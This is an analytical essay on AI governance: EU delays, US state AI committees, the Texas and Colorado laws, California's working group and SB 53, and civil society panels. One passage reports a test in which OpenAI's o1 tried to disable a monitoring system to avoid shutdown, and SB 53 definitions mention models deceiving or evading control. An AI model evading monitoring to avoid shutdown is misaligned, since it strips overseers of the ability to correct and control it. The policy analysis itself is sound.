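One proposal could help people who face discrimination by making it easier to test AI for bias. As the US Chamber of Commerce's commissioners had heard, privacy rules discourage companies from collecting the data on race they need for such tests. The act already made an exception for high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed extending it to all AI systems and models. But the Commission also proposed relaxing the condition for using such data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", which would give companies more room to handle sensitive information.

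By spring 2026 the Council and Parliament had settled their positions and were about to negotiate. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which about 40 groups signed, urged them to reject the bill. The signatories objected that the Commission had carried out neither an impact assessment nor adequate consultation. They welcomed both institutions' decision to restore registration, but complained that companies would not have to list the countries where they sold a system or their reasons for claiming an exemption. They also opposed limits on the power of equality and human rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies, and a plan by Parliament that they thought would weaken protection in medical AI.

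The delay would mainly affect the rules against everyday harms. Duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to postpone them. A developer would therefore have to assess whether its model could escape human control well before an employer had to meet the act's requirements for hiring software. The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to an important decision about them, but the Commission confirmed that this right would have no practical effect until the high-risk rules started. A job applicant rejected by software might have to wait until December 2027 to claim an explanation.

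## State study committees in the United States

American states have been writing AI rules while the EU postpones its own on hiring software. States had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, and 31 states have set up committees to study AI. Few of these committees attract notice outside their own state. The best evidence about them is a comparison of their reports that Migineishvili and colleagues published in July 2026. Four of the six researchers work at the University of Washington, one at Carnegie Mellon University and one at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

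### How the researchers compared the reports

The researchers ran 64 search phrases for each state, such as "state legislature AI committee", and checked the first ten results. They left out committees set up by courts. Of the 31 states with a committee, 18 had published at least one report. Vermont's report is from 2020, and most of the others are from 2024 or later. The reports range from 5 to 100 pages.

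Several researchers read a sample of seven reports and drew up a list of things to look for. One then applied the list to all 18 reports, and the rest of the team reviewed the findings.

The researchers made two comparisons. In the first, they scored how each report treated AI's benefits and risks in nine fields, including health, education and agriculture. A report got 0 if it ignored the benefits in a field, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them properly. They scored risks the same way. The highest possible total for a field across all the reports was 36.

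For the second, they matched every risk in the reports to the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They then compared the share of state reports that included each risk with the share of the repository's 65 research frameworks that did. They counted only explicit dangers, so a warning that personal data might leak would count, but the statement "data privacy is important" would not.

### More on benefits than on harms

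Benefits scored higher than risks almost everywhere. In government services, the benefits scored 30 out of 36 and the risks 21. In health, the figures were 23 and 17. Several committees described how AI could help farmers, but none named a risk to farming. The gap between benefit and risk scores remained after the researchers accounted for likely similarities among scores from the same state or field.

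The committees' aims explain some of this. Eleven reports gave economic growth as a reason for the committee's work, and ten gave better government services. Fifteen also listed responsible governance of AI as an aim, but mostly as a condition for getting the benefits. New Jersey's committee argued against waiting until people understood generative AI better, because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". State politics therefore also involves a fear of falling behind rivals, although the rivals are usually other states.

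The second comparison shows which risks the committees noticed. The number of reports in brackets follows from the percentages.

| Risk | State reports naming it | Research frameworks naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% (11) | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% (9) | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% (9) | 33% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% (8) | 59% |
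| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% (8) | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% (3) | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 16% (3) | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 16% (3) | 38% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% (1) | 33% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | 0% (0) | 48% |

The paper's table gives 16% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its text gives 13%. The table is probably right, because three of the 18 reports make 16.7% and no whole number of them makes 13%.

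State committees named discrimination about as often as researchers did, but they were three times as likely to name unequal performance, where a system works less well for some groups than for others. They often blamed training data that under-represents those groups, and many expected transparency to help.

The committees said much less about catastrophic risk. No state report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which is the repository's closest heading to loss of control. The US Chamber of Commerce's commission, the Atlantic Council's, the National Security Commission on AI and the EU's expert group all at least mentioned loss of control. Two state reports mentioned that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities, which is a separate heading. Only one committee raised loss of human agency, a different risk in which people let software make too many of their decisions.

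### How far to trust the gaps

With only 18 reports, one more or one fewer moves a figure by almost six percentage points. The researchers also used a lenient cut-off for significance, 1.28 on a scale where statisticians usually look for about 2. Even so, the gaps on concentration of power and environmental harm didn't pass it, so those two figures are weak evidence of neglect. The zero is much stronger evidence, because if state committees named that risk as often as the research frameworks do, the chance that all 18 would leave it out is below one in 100,000.

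The comparison also favours the frameworks, as the researchers acknowledge, because the repository contains only documents meant to catalogue risks, while a committee report on state computer systems has a different purpose. But the frameworks' advantage in overall coverage is small. The study's percentages add up to an average of about six of the 24 risks per state report and about eight per framework. The two groups differ more in which risks they cover, and the way the researchers chose the frameworks doesn't fully explain that difference.

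Some of the counts may be too low because the researchers counted only explicit dangers. A committee that recommended strong privacy protections without describing a leak would count as silent on privacy. The counts also depend heavily on one person's reading. The paper contains slips, such as abbreviating Arkansas as "AK" and in places calling it Alaska, a state that had no committee.

The committees' mandates matter more than any of these problems. Connecticut asked its working group about the "ethical and equitable use of artificial intelligence by state government". Indiana's task force studied AI in state agencies, Oklahoma's wrote a strategy for them, Wisconsin's looked at the workforce, and South Dakota's combined AI with children's access to the internet. An official choosing software to check benefit claims has good reason to worry that it will work badly for some claimants, but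 little reason to think about engineered viruses. The sample also leaves out California's 2025 report on frontier models, so the zero does not cover everything states have published.

Timing is a weaker excuse for these committees' omissions than for those of the Chamber's commission. At least nine of the 18 reports date from 2024, the year a State Department contractor publicly named loss of control as a catastrophic risk.

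### Who the committees heard

Many committees praised public participation. Wisconsin's committee wanted workers to "have a seat at the table", and Washington's wanted the state to broaden public engagement. But Migineishvili and colleagues found that industry and government were well represented on the committees, while fewer included labour organisations or community groups.

The study's fullest example is New Jersey, whose committee wrote that the state should prioritise underserved communities and listed government, academia and the private sector as contributors to its report. Of the 35 outside participants, 19 came from industry, including Microsoft and several start-ups. Eleven were academics and three represented civic groups, one of whom was affiliated with a government body. The study does not classify the other two. Kentucky's committee heard from government officials and from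 people at Microsoft and Google.

The paper doesn't include a count like New Jersey's for the other states, so it can't show that committees with more industry witnesses named fewer risks. It suggests that industry's presence may help explain why the reports treat the spread of AI as inevitable. Almost no committee considered slowing or refusing it.

Many of the recommendations were vague. The most common was to teach schoolchildren, workers and the public about AI, and several committees recommended creating another committee. Arkansas's committee advised the state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" without defining misuse, and Vermont's committee advised against any new regulation for the time being. Texas and Colorado are more useful for tracing influence because their committees dealt with specific legal duties and both states later passed laws.

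### Texas: from risk assessments to bad intentions

Texas created an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council in 2023 to examine the state government's own software. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that welcomed the appointments, described the council's task as taking an inventory of state agencies' AI and deciding whether the agencies needed a code of ethics. The council had seven members. Industry Insider's *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* reported that two Republican legislators, Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, would lead it.

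The council went further than its mandate. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, its 2024 report proposed compulsory risk assessments for government bodies and companies that use high-risk AI, as well as transparency standards for high-risk AI in the private sector. The state abolished the council on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated Act relating to the creation of the artificial intelligence advisory council*.

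Capriglione's first bill for the 2025 session, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, took the same approach. It defined algorithmic discrimination and high-risk systems much as Colorado's 2024 act had. The summary in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* lists impact assessments for high-risk systems and consumer disclosures among the bill's requirements.

The Texas Legislature passed a different bill, *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not define high-risk AI or require companies to assess a system's risks before using it. *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* (McGinnis and Carter, 2025) describes it as a targeted approach with "fewer obligations on commercial entities".

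The act mostly bans AI built or used for a harmful purpose. It prohibits developing or using a system intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and using one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on a protected group, which lawyers call disparate impact, "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Fines are up to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't fix, with daily fines for a violation that continues.

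The intent requirement fits badly with the reasons lawmakers gave for acting. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, witnesses had warned that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". The act's ban on discrimination requires intent, so it would not cover a company that harms people inadvertently. General civil rights law still applies to such a company, but the AI act adds little to it.

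Lawmakers adopted more of the council's advice on government than of its advice on private companies, dropping the recommended duty for companies to assess risk. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and they may not use AI to give people social scores that lead to unfair treatment. Social scoring was one of the red lines that members of the EU's expert group had proposed. A separate law, SB 1964, provides for a code of ethics and minimum standards for high-risk AI in the public sector, according to *AI Legislation from the 89th Legislative Session* (2025), a summary by the education group EdTX.

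The texts of the two bills don't show who asked for the change. The final act still presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter imposes no general duty of care. The phrase looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

The council's influence on either bill is also hard to isolate. Capriglione chaired a separate body, the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, which published its own *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), and the analysis of the final bill credits that committee's witnesses. Since Capriglione led both bodies and wrote the first bill, he may have carried the ideas from one to the next himself.

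The act created a council of seven members of the public, which can advise and train officials but cannot issue binding rules. One of its tasks is to evaluate "potential instances of regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies". None of the earlier commissions in the United States or the EU had a comparable instruction.

### Colorado: a law that never took effect

After passing its AI Act, which imposes a duty of care, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) turned an existing task force on facial recognition into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force that same year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act reluctantly. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he warned in his signing statement that it could stifle innovation, asked legislators to refine its definitions, and called for a uniform federal rule.

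The task force had 26 members and met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the author of the act, chaired it. The members included people from Consumer Reports and CDT, so consumer advocates had seats as well as a chance to testify. Companies, investors and trade groups, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, gave 14 of the 24 presentations listed on the agendas, a slightly larger share than industry had in New Jersey. Academics and policy or public interest groups gave seven, and state agencies gave three.

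Business groups attacked the act itself. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called it "Deeply Flawed" in its letter to the task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025). At the last hearing, according to Byte Back, business and public interest groups argued over how much companies should disclose. In response to worries about trade secrets, public interest groups said the disclosures would show whether a company was obeying the law without giving its secrets to competitors.

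The *Report and Recommendations* (2025) of Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force sorts proposed changes into four groups by how close the members were to agreement. They agreed outright on only a "handful of relatively minor" changes. For the fourth group, where disagreement was firm, they made no substantive recommendations and asked for creative solutions. The report was at least candid about these disagreements, whereas the EU's expert group and the National Security Commission both presented a consensus and left readers to find out about their disputes from other sources.

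Discrimination was the only one of the nine risks the report covered at any length. The task force's mandate was to protect consumers and workers, and the report does not mention weapons, energy, market power or loss of control.

The disputes continued, and the legislature postponed the act, which was due to take effect in February 2026. The act then faced a challenge in federal court, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending. The governor's working group produced its proposal in March, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a senator introduced the new bill on May 1. By May 9 it had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Rodriguez was a lead sponsor of this law too.

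The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) resolved several of the disputes that had defeated the task force.

| What the task force could not agree on | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|
| Whether to keep a duty of care | Drops it |
| Which tools the law should cover | Covers a tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome |
| Whether companies get a chance to fix violations | Gives them 60 days' notice, until 2030, if a fix is possible |
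| A person's right to appeal | Gives a right to human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Trade secrets | Lets a company withhold them if it tells the person that it has done so |

Business groups won most of these points, above all the first, but consumers kept some useful rights. The law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Companies must tell people in advance that they use software in such decisions. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. Anyone who reviews the decision must have the power to overturn it and must not "default to the system output".

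From 2027, a job applicant rejected by software in Colorado could learn how the software contributed to the decision, correct false information about herself, and ask a person to reconsider. In Texas, the AI act would help her only if the attorney general could prove that someone intended to discriminate. Neither state now requires employers to check whether software is biased before using it, though the Texas council's proposal and Colorado's first act would both have required this in some form.

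### The rules still being written

Colorado never implemented its 2024 act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* on November 20. Companies' duties under its replacement start on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's new privacy rules on automated decisions. As of early December 2026, no Colorado employer had had to comply with either version.

The attorney general must write detailed rules by the same date, which gives companies another chance to influence the result. Weiser's department published an interim draft on October 6. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes in late October.

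In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a phased start or at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw reasonably replied that this promise would not bind the department later. He also argued that parts of the draft went beyond the statute and asked for an estimate of the costs to business.

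Crenshaw thanked the department for changes it had already made in response to comments in September, so at least some industry objections had affected the text. It is not yet clear which of the protections in the table will be weaker by January.

### Do committees produce laws?

States with AI committees are more likely to pass consumer protection laws, according to a 2024 study by Srinivas Parinandi and three co-authors that Migineishvili and colleagues cite. The study is the main statistical evidence that committees affect legislation.

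It does not establish that the committees caused the laws. A legislature interested in technology may well set up a committee and pass laws for the same reason. The law can also come first, as in Colorado, where legislators passed the 2024 act before the task force had met. The legislature's staff describe the 2026 law as following "several task forces" (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*), which is true but doesn't show how much any of them contributed.

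Counting laws also gives weak and strong laws equal weight. Colorado would count as having a consumer protection law both before and after it removed the duty of care, and Texas would count even though its act omits the state council's main proposal for companies.

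## California's expert working group and its frontier AI law

Academics wrote California's 2025 report on frontier models, and it focused mainly on catastrophic risk. Fifteen weeks after they finished it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law made California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

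### SB 1047 and the campaign against it

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had tried to pass a stricter law the year before. His bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the whole model down, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused deaths or property damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have written guidance and adjusted the law's scope.

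Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes "staunch resistance" to the bill in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Opponents argued that Congress should set any such rules. They also argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of models, which was the Chamber of Commerce commission's principle of neutrality. They expected liability to deter companies from publishing models that anyone can modify, because a developer can't control what others do with a copy. A few companies disagreed. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

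Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should not regulate national security risks. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a company used its model, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The first objection implies covering more models, while the second implies loosening the requirements for those already covered.

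In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi attacked regulating the use of AI models instead of their development, arguing that nobody could enforce limits on use against a dangerous model's users, let alone against the model itself. That criticism is strong where the danger lies in the information a model can provide. The same model may handle a hospital's scheduling and give advice on pathogens, and only its developer can test it before release.

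### An academic commission

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to help the state write better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a pioneer of computer vision; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their task was to analyse frontier models' abilities and "attendant risks" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their mandate left out questions about AI at work, which the governor assigned to separate talks among academics, unions and companies.

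The three leaders recruited twenty colleagues as writers and advisers, all from their own institutions. They published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on June 17 and summarizes the criticisms and what the group changed. It doesn't name the critics, but it gives much more information about the feedback than the Atlantic Council did.

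The report identifies its authors by their universities or by Carnegie, but some also had commercial ties. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and had argued publicly against SB 1047 in August 2024, the month the legislature passed it. Chayes had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft. Two senior advisers, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, had co-founded AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* describes the group as "industry experts", which is misleading because no member represented a company.

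The obvious objection was that Newsom had given the subject to an opponent of SB 1047, the bill he had just vetoed. The choice of reviewers partly answers this, since two of them, Yoshua Bengio and the Harvard lawyer Lawrence Lessig, had publicly backed the bill. The report also took catastrophic risk more seriously than a company trying to avoid regulation would have liked. The objection is stronger on remedies, because the group did not propose liability for harm, one of the things the industry had most disliked.

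### Acting on incomplete evidence

The working group sorted risks by the strength of the evidence, following the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. Scams, bias and privacy violations had already caused clear harm. The evidence on AI-aided biological attacks, hacking, large-scale job losses and loss of control was growing but incomplete. The group concentrated on biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, although a government that acted only on proven harm would start with scams, bias and privacy violations.

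The group defended this choice by arguing that observed harm is only one kind of evidence. People can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and governments can also learn from tests, simulations and the history of other industries. The group described how tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while funding public doubt, and how oil companies predicted global warming fairly accurately decades ago but told the public that the science was uncertain. Some commenters found the comparison unfair to AI developers, who publish safety reports voluntarily, but the group had already written that it did not assume they had the same motives. The comparison depends only on the weaker claim that a company may know more about its product's dangers than the public does and have a financial reason to keep quiet.

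The evidence on AI itself came mainly from laboratory tests. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. An earlier model, o1, tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of runs of a test that gave it reason to believe its operators would shut it down. The group thought such results probably showed no immediate danger but made it harder to trust tests of whether people could control a model. It also suggested that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

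The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Its proposals had four main parts:

- Developers should publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing and how people use their models. In a 2024 index of major developers, the average score for openness about risk reduction was 31%, and for a model's effects after release it was 15%.
- Outside evaluators should test models, with legal protection. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so people who expose a flaw risk losing access or being sued.
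- Whistleblower protection could extend beyond illegal acts, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents to the government, and users should be able to. The definition of an incident should start narrow so that minor reports don't bury important ones.

The group conceded that companies often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it. It also noted the criticism that disclosure can become "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing. It answered that journalists, researchers and officials can act on what companies publish, but this assumes that somebody has the time and money to read it.

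### Grades for the nine risks

| Risk | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Mentioned | Bias as a risk with clear evidence of harm |
| Privacy and surveillance | Mentioned | Privacy violations as another such risk; surveillance does not appear |
| Jobs and working conditions | Mentioned | A statement that the subject is out of scope |
| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Market concentration, in a list of risks |
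| Environmental harm | Mentioned | A statement that data centres' effects are out of scope |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Recommended on | Disclosure and outside testing of dangerous abilities |
| Military accident and escalation | Absent | Nuclear weapons appear only as an analogy and as something AI might help people build |
| Loss of control | Recommended on | The same measures, and oversight of models that companies use internally |
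| Falling behind a rival country | Discussed | Safety failures could damage the credibility of American AI abroad |

These grades are nearly the reverse of the Chamber commission's, which were high on discrimination, privacy and jobs. A stricter reader might give California only "discussed" on loss of control, because the group wrote its remedies for frontier risks in general.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not cover jobs, data centres or the "full range" of misuse, and attribute these limits to their reading of Newsom's request. They do not list discrimination among the exclusions. They give bias as an example of proven harm, but make no proposal about it and do not explain why.

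Whether that matters depends on who else was dealing with it. In the month before the veto, Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes, performers' likenesses, training data and health insurers' use of AI. None of the bills his office listed concerned hiring software or data centres' use of power and water. California's privacy regulator later wrote rules on automated decisions, so hiring got some attention.

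### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group published anything. He rewrote it in July around the group's findings on transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. All three leaders of the working group endorsed it in a joint statement, which appears in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

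The law's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), name the working group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. The group had called "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments of transparency, but the law's version of that sentence leaves out third-party evaluations.

| Subject | Working group | SB 53 |
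|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Avoid thresholds based on company size, or on computing power alone | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety practices | Publish risks and safeguards | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it |
| Outside assessment | Independent testing; legal protection for researchers | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part; no protection for researchers |
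| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law; weigh covering contractors | Covers catastrophic dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | The same, within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Changing the thresholds | Keep both the numbers and the measures easy to update | The Department of Technology advises each year; the legislature decides |

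The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The EU's code of practice covers similar risks. The law applies the group's idea of marginal risk by excluding information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and therefore most military accidents.

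SB 53 put loss of control into American law, and Stix and colleagues trace the provision to the working group's report. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used inside the company, before any release, will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

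The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model is reportable if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, although such a break-in could be the kind of early warning the working group wanted governments to receive.

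### What companies asked for and what they got

Business groups had learned from the veto, and they used the working group's report against SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly wrote that they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. They quoted the working group's warning that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, and argued, reasonably, that a revenue threshold would miss such companies. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase in that threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempts more companies, among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

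The other changes mostly favoured developers too. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, let the attorney general adjust the law's scope, protected contractors who reported dangers, and set fines of up to $10 million. The final law requires no audits, leaves the scope to the legislature, does not protect contractors and caps fines at $1 million per violation. But it lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries, from the 100 deaths described in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

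California dropped liability and mandatory audits at different stages. SB 1047's penalties for harm were already gone when the working group made its recommendations, and SB 53 punishes only breaches of its own rules, such as hiding an incident or ignoring a published framework. The working group recommended independent assessment and an earlier version of SB 53 required it, but legislators removed the requirement in the last weeks before the bill passed. The loss of mandatory audits is therefore better evidence of lobbying after the report than of bias in the report.

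Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. Anthropic supported it. In its letter to legislators, the company said it would prefer a federal law, and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that it and its main rivals already did most of what the bill required. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic, while stopping competitors from quietly cutting back on safety. This gave the company a commercial motive to support the bill, but it is also a sound argument for a legal minimum.

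The bill's sponsors were Encode, a youth-led campaign on AI, and two advocacy organisations, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its other supporters included research groups that worry about human extinction, child-safety campaigners, the state federation of labour unions and the Service Employees International Union. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, as a supporter. The unions won no provisions on automation, but they got three of the fourteen seats on a body that will plan CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers. CalCompute came from SB 1047, not from the working group, and planning can start only if the legislature funds it.

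### New York's RAISE Act and the first year of SB 53

According to Pluribus News' *Newsom signs California AI safety bill*, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan had introduced similar bills by the time Newsom signed SB 53, and New York's legislature had passed one, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version New York's legislature passed gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. Companies must comply starting in January 2027.

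SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law does not provide for government inspections of developers' models or require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers also write the frameworks that the state enforces. Because a company is easier to fine if its promises are precise, the law gives cautious developers a reason to keep them vague.

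A dispute over that rule arose within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to examine such a question, but under SB 53 only the attorney general can take it to court.

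The public can't yet see how many incidents developers have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports that doesn't identify the companies. The Department of Technology's first advice on the thresholds is due by the same date. It will have to address a problem that the working group raised in 2025. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build a dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold.

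## Civil society panels and the two kinds of risk they stress

SB 53 had supporters who rarely campaign together, including researchers who worry that AI could wipe out humanity and unions that worry about pay and surveillance at work. Most groups that campaign on AI focus mainly on one of two kinds of risk. Rights, labour and consumer groups concentrate on harms that people already suffer, such as wrongful arrests, insecure work and polluted air, while catastrophic-risk groups concentrate on weapons, war and loss of control.

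Both camps have convened bodies to influence lawmakers. These bodies had no official mandate, and several published only a statement or a meeting summary.

### The People's AI Action Plan

More than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan on July 22, 2025, the day before the White House released its own plan. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, helped lead the coalition. Its members, which joined by endorsing the plan, included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Consumer Federation of America and Friends of the Earth. The coalition had no AI companies and no groups that work mainly on loss of control over AI.

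The coalition's statement is short and contains no draft legislation. Its four aims are public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. Its most specific demand is that teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and the communities AI affects most should decide where and how it is used, and be free to reject it. Almost none of the state study committees had considered refusing AI.

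The coalition left the details to its members. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, used *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* to ask for fair access to computing and for structural separation, which stops a company from both running a platform and competing on it. In a later toolkit for state and local governments, the AI Now Institute urged councils to pass water ordinances and restrict data centres that don't serve the community's interests.

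The coalition expected the White House to answer such demands by pointing to China. According to the AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*, the institute's co-director Amba Kak told reporters that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the reply would be "But what about China?"

### *Artificial Power*

Seven weeks earlier, AI Now had published *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a much longer report by three of its staff. They thanked 51 people for contributions and feedback. They had chosen these people themselves, mostly from unions, antitrust groups, universities and digital rights organisations. One exception was Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

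Brennan and colleagues wanted policymakers to ask who gains power from AI, instead of whether a particular system is good or bad. Their argument starts around 2012, when researchers found they could greatly improve models by using more data and computing power. That favoured the few companies that already had both. New companies still depend on these giants, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues took this as evidence that start-ups can't reach enough users without a technology giant's infrastructure.

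Employers, police forces and government agencies buy AI systems and use them on people who often don't know about them and can't opt out. This gives the buyers power over those people even if the systems work badly.

The report urged governments to press on with antitrust cases like the one against Google, and campaigners to reject the industry's plans for ever larger models. It also argued that AI was a financial bubble with no profitable uses in sight and that systems often failed at basic tasks. Models have improved greatly since June 2025, so its account of those failures is out of date. The main argument still stands, because the report says it holds "whether or not the technology even works well".

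### Members of the public chosen by lot

The coalition and AI Now both relied on organisations to speak for the public, whereas a citizens' panel asks members of the public directly. Its organisers draw names by lottery, adjust the selection to match the population, and give members time to hear experts and discuss what they hear.

The People's Panel on AI did this on a small scale in Britain in 2023. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought eleven people to the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the government's AI Safety Summit. After several days of listening to speakers and questioning them, the panel called for an international governing body that included citizens, a continuing public voice in British decisions on AI, and help for workers as their jobs changed. Most of these recommendations are about who should make decisions, so the checklist of nine risks is a poor way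 to assess them.

Eleven people can't represent a country's opinion. Choosing them by lottery does prevent the organisers from picking members who already agree with them, a safeguard that none of the commissions in the earlier sections had, although the organisers still choose the speakers.

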